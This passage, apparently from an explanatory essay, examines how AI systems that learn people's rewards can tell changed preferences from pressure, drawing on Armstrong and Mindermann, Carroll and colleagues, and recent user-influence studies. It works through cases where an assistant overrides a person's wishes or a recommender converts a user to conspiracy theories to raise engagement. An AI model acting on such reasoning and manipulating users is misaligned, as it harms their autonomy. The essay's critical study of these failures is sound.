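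Repeating a task with a known reward can help show whether a person's reward or planner has changed. Suppose Anna can earn £20 by finishing a short task before 7 a.m. on a day off. She manages this five times out of ten in March and again in October. Her morning willpower seems unchanged, so her new workday habit is more likely to reflect a change in what she wants. If she had managed it nine times out of ten in October, better willpower could explain both that improvement and the new habit.

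The comparison assumes that £20 matters as much to her in October as in March, and that she plans the same way for the paid task as for work. Shah and colleagues call their version of the second assumption very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. In Anna's case, the test would miss her manager's pressure, which affects her workdays but not her days off.

### Judgements that people share

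People routinely distinguish a change in what someone wants from a response to pressure, and they often agree on which it is. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work in which people had little trouble recognising and allowing for one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share normative assumptions. They suggest looking for a minimal set of these assumptions that engineers could build into a machine.

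One way would be to describe many cases of changed behaviour, ask people whether each one involved a change in wants, and train a program on their answers. Another would be to write the assumptions down. Most people would probably accept that wants change more slowly than beliefs, and that a sudden change in someone's deepest wants usually has a cause that others can see. These two assumptions make nightly reversals of Anna's wants very unlikely. They don't rule out the explanation that she has always wanted the opposite of what she seems to want, so the machine would also need to assume that people are usually at least somewhat good at getting what they want.

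People can also use shared judgements to choose between the two accounts of Anna's new habit. Suppose her manager goes on holiday for two weeks and she starts snoozing again. Most people would conclude that she had been getting up out of fear. Her behaviour fits equally well with her liking her job only when her manager is there, but people would reject that explanation because of what they assume about wants.

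However, these judgements vary with culture, person and occasion, as Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence shows. They also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. A program trained on such judgements would therefore also learn something about who the judges were and how they were questioned. The judges may also change over time. If they come to see fear of a manager as an ordinary reason for getting up, a program trained on their new answers would classify the same behaviour differently.

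Judgments also depend on how a case is described. Carroll and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a system can change what a man wants by showing him conspiracy theories. They point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, even though readers of the first story may feel sure that the man's new wants shouldn't count. Judges therefore rely on details that a record of states, actions and rewards leaves out, and whoever writes the descriptions can affect their verdicts.

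The disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann cite give little reason to think anyone would accept a degenerate explanation, such as that Anna hates everything she does. Shared assumptions could therefore rule out such explanations, even if judges disagree about whether she came to like her job or gave in to her manager.

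## What follows for an AI system that influences the person it learns from?

So far the observer has mostly watched Anna or asked her questions, but a system that also acts can change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and naively concludes that they really like what they bought. An appendix to their paper applies planners and reward functions to this and other cases, including propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

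### Three accounts of one intervention

In the appendix's example, the system's only action is to set a switch at the start, which then never moves again. If the system sets the switch to 0, the person follows her ordinary policy, and if it sets the switch to 1, she follows the policy that is best for a new reward function the system chooses.

Suppose Anna's bedside assistant could turn her into someone who spends every morning making her bed perfectly. Her full policy covers both positions of the switch, because a policy includes what she would do if someone manipulated her. Her behaviour rules out constant rationality with constant wants, which leaves three pairs:

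- Anna is rational throughout, and the intervention changed her reward function. She now wants a perfect bed.
- The intervention made her planner indifferent, so she would make the bed whatever she wanted. Her reward function also changed, and by coincidence it now favours a perfect bed.
- Her reward function is the same as before. The intervention forces her to make the bed regardless.

### Overriding as regret

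Armstrong and Mindermann say that the last account describes *overriding*, which they define through regret. Given a compatible pair, the system's action overrides the person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret for that function. Regret is the expected total reward of the best action open to the system minus that of the action it took.

Suppose the assistant's choice affects 50 mornings. Leaving Anna alone is worth 10 to her. Making her bed every morning is worth 8 under her old reward function and 50 under the new one, the maximum when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Under the old function, the intervention has a regret of 10 − 8 = 2, so it overrides her reward function if 2 counts as high. If her reward function really changes with the switch, the intervention has no regret, and leaving her alone has a regret of 50 − 10 = 40. By the definition,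 the assistant would then override her reward function by doing nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inaction can count as overriding, because their framework has no natural default. Failing to help a person become perfectly rational counts too. They say the main problem is that the framework does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

The definition refers to a planner and a reward function, but only the reward function affects whether the assistant counts as overriding Anna. Every compatible planner reproduces what she does, so the two accounts in which her reward changed give the same regrets. By Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, so we can't tell from that behaviour whether the assistant overrode her. Under the degenerate explanations, no intervention overrides her. If her reward is zero everywhere, both of the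 assistant's actions are worth 0. If she gets 1 for whatever she does, both are worth 50, and if she gets −1, both are worth −50.

### When overriding pays

Now suppose the assistant maximises expected reward and gives probability ε to the view that the intervention changes Anna's reward function. Leaving her alone is worth 10 on either view. The intervention is worth

50ε + 8(1 − ε) = 8 + 42ε

This exceeds 10 when ε is greater than 2/42, or about 4.8%, so an assistant that is 95% sure it would be forcing Anna to act against her wishes would still do it.

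The assistant also chooses the new reward function. The best choice is one that is easy to satisfy and only slightly reduces her reward under the old one. If she could make her bed in a few seconds, the intervention would be worth 9.9 under her old reward function, and the threshold would fall to 0.1/40.1, about 0.25%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a tiny probability.

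If the person is irrational, the system doesn't need ε. Suppose Anna's weak willpower means she collects only 7 when left alone, but she would earn 10 by pursuing her old reward perfectly. The assistant then gains 3 by replacing her policy with the best one for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

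In the appendix, ε is taken as given, and any reasonable prior should make it very small. But a small prior probability may not stay small. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that Anna would remain rational after the intervention and, independently, 99% sure that her reward function would not change. It then learns that she would make her bed every morning. This rules out the account in which she stays rational and her reward function stays the same, which had a prior probability of 89.1%. The remaining 10.9% includes the 1% in which her reward function changes, so ε rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9.2%, and the assistant intervenes.

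If it had started 99% sure that she would stay rational, ε would have risen to about 50%. The more firmly a system assumes that people are rational, the more readily it interprets forced behaviour as a change in what they want. Further observation can't correct this, because the three remaining accounts predict the same behaviour.

### Reward functions that a system can change

Carroll and colleagues built a more general model for systems that influence people over many steps. The standard model of a decision problem, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* consists of

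⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of states, A is the set of the system's actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so the system's action can change both.

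In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so he values being shown them at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown more at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

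| Reward function used | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original one | −1,000 | 100 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Whichever he has at each step | 800 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best under every reward function that Bob could have. A system that maximises his reward as he experiences it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, doing nothing yields a reward of 20 and showing conspiracies yields 0, but over three steps the rewards are 30 and 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

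If everything is judged by Bob's final reward function, converting him is worthwhile even in a single step, because he ends up pleased with the change. Using his initial function protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one. Other objectives try to rule out influence directly. One evaluates the system by the reward functions Bob would have had without it. Another maximises his reward at each step but forbids any policy that alters how his reward functions develop. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

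### Where the reward functions come from

The comparison of objectives assumes that the system already knows every reward function and how its actions change them. Carroll and colleagues state this assumption openly and argue that it strengthens their conclusion, because a problem that remains even with full knowledge isn't caused by uncertainty.

Their appendix sketches how a researcher might learn these things in practice. The researcher would group many people by cognitive state, infer one reward function for each group, and then use records of people over time to learn how they move between states. This requires that different people can share a cognitive state, that everyone's state changes by the same rules, and that the researcher can observe each person's state. In the closest existing procedure they know of, which some of them tested in simulation in 2022, the learner inferred cognitive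 states from a user's history, but the procedure assumed that users were noisily rational.

Inferring a reward function for each group also requires a planner for each group. The appendix informally defines a person's reward function in a cognitive state as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output for that person in that state. If the technique assumes noisy rationality, a two-week illness that makes Anna oversleep can look like a change in her reward function. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques mix preferences with biases, hunger and beliefs, and their model leaves open which of these should count. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the point that learning human biases is impossible in general.

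Even if we knew all the reward functions, we might not know which one should count. Diana's case has the same mathematics as Bob's, but in hers the influence seems desirable. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. If a system may face either case, any objective that uses only the numbers will treat Bob and Diana alike. Anyone who thinks that Diana should get the nudge and Bob should be left alone must consider such an objective wrong in one of the two cases. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise treats alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count.

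### One record, three verdicts

An objective that forbids changing a person's preferences has to distinguish a change of reward from a change of planner. Suppose Anna would snooze on all ten of the next ten workdays without her assistant. If the assistant gives her a pep talk every morning, she snoozes on the first three days and gets up on the other seven. Doing what she wants is worth 1 each morning, and doing the opposite is worth −1.

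The assistant's designers want it to maximise her reward at each step without changing how her reward function develops. Whether the pep talks meet this requirement depends on which explanation of her behaviour the designers accept.

| Account of the pep talks | Total reward with them | Total reward without them | Did they change her reward? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She came to want to get up | 10 | 10 | Yes | Forbidden |
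| She always wanted to get up and found the willpower | 4 | −10 | No | Recommended |
| She always wanted to snooze and gave in to pressure | −4 | 10 | No | Permitted, but worse than doing nothing |

These correspond to the switched, released and overridden readings of Armstrong's button agent. In the last row, the rule against changing preferences doesn't protect Anna, because pressure that doesn't change what she wants doesn't break the rule. Only the loss of reward counts against the pep talks, and an observer can't calculate that loss without knowing what she wants.

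The same problem arises with influences other than pep talks. If planners may change, any single unchanging reward function fits any record of behaviour, so whatever a system does to Anna, her behaviour is consistent with an account in which her wants stayed the same. Even if the assistant has no effect on her habits, reversing the signs of both her planner and her non-zero reward function on the day it arrives gives an equally consistent account in which it changed what she wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system changed someone's preferences.

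Another of the eight objectives, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between Anna's reward functions. It requires the system's policy to score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function she could have. But behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, so for every R, the system must also consider −R. A policy that scores at least as well as doing nothing under both must score exactly the same as doing nothing under both. A system that met this requirement for every possible reward function could therefore do nothing useful.

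### How recent studies decide that preferences have changed

Protecting the preferences a person would otherwise have had also requires knowing what would have happened without the system. A randomised experiment can show how people would have behaved, on average, by comparing those who use the system with those who don't. Researchers still have to decide whether a difference in behaviour or answers is a difference in preferences.

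*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used these versions also scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future.

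Kirk and colleagues measured behavior as well as ratings. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to a model only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

They describe the overall pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. If the reward is what people enjoy, the growing attachment is a failure of the planner, but if it is what they seek out, their reward changed. A month with a relationship-seeking model also brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, so it isn't clear that the attachment was good for participants.

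Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification did not detectably change. Whether the feed appears to have changed their preferences therefore depends on whether an observer measures preferences by policy priorities or by party identification.

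The priorities may also have changed because the person's beliefs did. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it, even if she cares about safety as much as before. In this framework, that is a change of planner.

Gauthier and colleagues found no comparable effect when people switched the algorithm off. One reason they give is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. Lasting effects can therefore come from a change in what people see. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a temporary content-moderation campaign made a platform more engaging long after it ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommendation algorithm, which had learned from how users behaved during the campaign.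 They used changes in the mix of content shown, among other evidence, to distinguish this from persuasion. Users could have kept behaving differently because the feed had changed, even if their wants and planner had not.

The choice of comparison can also hide influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) compared personalised language models with a non-personalised one over five days of advice-seeking by 992 people. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. Those changes don't count as an effect of personalisation when the baseline is the non-personalised model, but they might count as influence when the baseline is having no model at all.

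The wording of a question can affect which answers researchers can compare. In a three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) asked people at the start about "an AI chatbot" in general, then each week about the particular chatbot they were using. The researchers left the initial answers out of their main analysis of this measure because the two questions asked about different things.

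Researchers can set up the influence in simulations. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to play 50 users of a film recommender that offered only action and horror. The simulated users tended to rate those genres more highly as they scrolled, particularly after 20 pages, and *SimUSER* treats this as a growing preference. The same ratings would result if the users had merely become more generous towards familiar genres.

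Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. One harm they define is a user making a value judgement that isn't true to their values. Because conversations often don't reveal what users value or what they go on to do, the study mostly measures the *potential* for such harm, for example when a user leaves a moral judgement to the assistant. It found severe potential for harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

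Sharma and colleagues relied partly on users' regret as evidence of actual harm. Some users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Treating the regret as evidence of what users really value means trusting their later judgement over their earlier one. In Bob's case, trusting the later judgement favours converting him, because he ends up glad that it happened. Researchers would also find no regret if an assistant had changed its users thoroughly enough.
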